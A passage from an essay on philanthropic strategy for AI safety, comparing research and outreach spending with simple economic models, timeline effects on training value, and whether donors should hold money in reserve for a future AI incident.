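The exponents show how strongly safety responds to each budget. A 1% increase in research spending raises safety by about *a*%, and a 1% increase in outreach spending raises it by about *b*%. The next research dollar therefore adds *a* × safety ÷ *R*, and the next outreach dollar adds *b* × safety ÷ *O*. Dividing the second by the first gives:

value of an outreach dollar ÷ value of a research dollar = (*b* ÷ *a*) × (*R* ÷ *O*)

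With $200 million for research and $20 million for outreach, *R* ÷ *O* is 10. If the exponents are equal, the next outreach dollar does ten times as much good as the next research dollar. Research is the better choice only if *a* is more than ten times *b*.

This is a strong result from very little information, and it comes partly from the choice of function. With a Cobb-Douglas function, safety is zero if either budget is zero. But companies do some safety research without donors, and newspapers warn people about AI without being paid to. A donor can account for this by adding the dollar value of that work to each budget. If companies spend $300 million on relevant research, the ratio rises from 10 to 25. If the donor instead leaves out company research and counts press coverage as worth $180 million of paid outreach, the ratio falls to 1, and the next dollar does equal good on both routes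 when the exponents are equal.

The function also fixes how easily one route can replace the other. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used a more general version for a funder who wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, to go well. They divided spending between research and "influence", which covers personal connections with AI developers as well as policy. A setting called *ρ* (rho) controls how well one can substitute for the other. Applied to the two budgets here, with equal weights, their function gives:

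value of an outreach dollar ÷ value of a research dollar = (*R* ÷ *O*)^(1 − *ρ*)

| *ρ* | How the routes relate | Value of an outreach dollar compared with a research dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each fully replaces the other | 1 |
| 0.3 | Cook and Corlouer's choice | 5 |
| 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 10 |
| −1 | Each is a poor replacement for the other | 100 |

In most of Cook and Corlouer's scenarios, the best plan split spending roughly equally between research and influence. When they treated the two as perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which had weaker diminishing returns in their model and lost its value more slowly. Influence includes far more than public outreach, so the even split doesn't mean that half the money should go to outreach. The inputs were also rough. The model has about 40 settings, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of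 his estimates, "sometimes no more".

All these functions assume that returns diminish smoothly, with each extra dollar doing slightly less than the last. They give misleading estimates when progress comes in jumps, as when a bill needs a majority or a safeguard works only once it is complete. They also leave out the possibility that spending does harm. If the next campaign would turn one party against regulation, *b* is negative, and the fact that the outreach budget is small is no reason to increase it.

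### Short timelines

A researcher who can start work today is useful even if very capable AI arrives in three years. In that time, a new fellow who needs a year of training could do two years of research, and an undergraduate eight years from finishing a PhD would not finish. If AI took 20 years to arrive, the fellow could do 19 years of research and the undergraduate could do 12 after the PhD. Training a fellow costs $40,800, which is about $20,400 per year of research if AI arrives in three years and $2,150 if it arrives in 20. The shorter timeline therefore makes a year of research from a new fellow almost ten times as expensive, while the price of a year from a trained researcher stays the same.

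Estimates of the value of training often assume long careers. Sam Holton, for instance, assumed that each new researcher from AI Safety Camp would do ten quality-adjusted years of work, though he noted that this depended on timelines. A researcher of average ability could not do that much work in three years. Short timelines also reduce the value of outreach that aims to recruit students, but not the value of a campaign for a bill that legislators will vote on next year.

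Public attention has the opposite problem, because it may fade before it is needed. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, while research loses about 3% of its value a year. Five years after the money is spent, 29% of the influence remains, compared with 86% of the research's value. These rates are guesses, and the model's influence includes relationships and policies, which probably last longer than opinions. In the experiment with the teacher's video, 56% of the persuasive effect remained after five weeks. At that rate, almost none would be left after a year, but the people who still agree after five weeks may be the ones most likely to stay persuaded.

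Attention therefore does the most good shortly before a decision, or when it produces something that lasts, such as a law or an institution. Even institutions can lose their value. Founders Pledge warns that political support for the UK AI Security Institute has weakened, and that the government could quickly dismantle what took years to build.

Cook and Corlouer also calculated how fast funders should spend. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and was hard to make safe, funders did best by spending about 35% of their money each year until 2030. With a median date of 2050, they did best by spending about 5 to 7% a year. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates that a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines, but came to expect short ones, would do 40% more good by changing its plans. A change in the other direction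 would gain only 20%, so in this model it is worse to be surprised by an early arrival than by a late one.

Other results are harder to believe. In a second version of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest spending began after the single most likely date for AGI, because the movement's resources were still growing quickly. One reader wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. Another model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, lets donors change their spending only once a decade, which is too slow for anyone who expects AGI within five years.

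In both versions of Cook and Corlouer's model, influence cannot delay AGI. They thought that allowing for delay would increase spending on influence, but wouldn't change the results much because funders could do too little about an early arrival. Donors who support a ban disagree that funders can do so little.

### Give now or keep money for an incident?

An incident such as the Hugging Face breach can make politicians listen to people they ignored the month before. A donor could therefore keep some money for the next one. Waiting costs something too, because other donors may pay for the best projects first. If a dollar does half as much good when the field's budget doubles:

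value of waiting a year = (1 + investment return) ÷ growth in the field's budget × (1 − *p* + *p* × *m*)

Here *p* is the chance of a major incident during the year and *m* is how many times more good a dollar does after one. A result above 1 means waiting is better.

Suppose the investment return is 5%, *p* is 30% and *m* is 3. If new donors add $300 million a year to a field that spends $1 billion, the budget grows by a factor of 1.3, and waiting does 1.05 ÷ 1.3 × 1.6 = 1.29 times as much good as giving now. If they add $4 billion, the budget grows fivefold and waiting does 0.34 times as much good. A dollar would then have to do about 13.5 times as much good after an incident for waiting to match giving now.

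Views about future funding therefore matter as much as views about incidents. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* expects so much money to arrive that almost anything with a clear case will get funded, while important projects that are hard to reason about will get too little attention. A donor who agrees should fund these hard-to-assess projects now. Coefficient Giving also says that extra funders can have an outsized effect only during a narrow window.

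For research, giving now looks better than holding money in reserve under most assumptions. The new money will reach research charities more easily than lobbyists, and research takes time, so a project that starts after an incident may finish after politicians have lost interest. A reserve makes more sense for lobbying and advertising, which can expand within weeks and may never receive much of the new money.

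Even on that route, some money has to be spent before a crisis. Chatham House recommends drafting plans in advance, because decision-makers won't have time to negotiate from scratch. Its example is an American-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to phase down gases called HFCs. The draft was ready years before it had enough political support. AI safety groups were less prepared when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and Founders Pledge describes dozens of organisations responding separately. A reserve can pay for advertisements after an incident, but it can't quickly buy a shared plan or staff whom legislators already trust.

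Cook and Corlouer's model gives another reason to keep the reserve small. They included a "fire alarm", after which funders know that AGI is about six months away. They assumed that funders could spend only 10% of their money in that time and that it would buy little. Doubling the spending rate produced about 3.5% more research or 7% more influence. The alarm improved the chances of success considerably, but it also meant that the best plan was to spend more beforehand. After an ordinary incident, funders would be less certain about what is coming but might have more time to act.

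Warning shots can stay useful for more than six months. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* notes that Congress passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. But Congress responded by speeding up American research. An AI incident could also prompt faster research, so donors who wait for one also need a plan for steering the response.

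Elections also create deadlines. *We need unhobbled donors* argued before the midterms that a dollar could buy things in 2026 that it could not in 2028, because candidates and the Trump administration were still forming their positions on AI. Money held back during those months to spend after an incident was not used in the primaries. The next comparable deadline is the first session of the new Congress, when the same $100,000 could help draft a bill before the next incident or advertise the bill afterwards.
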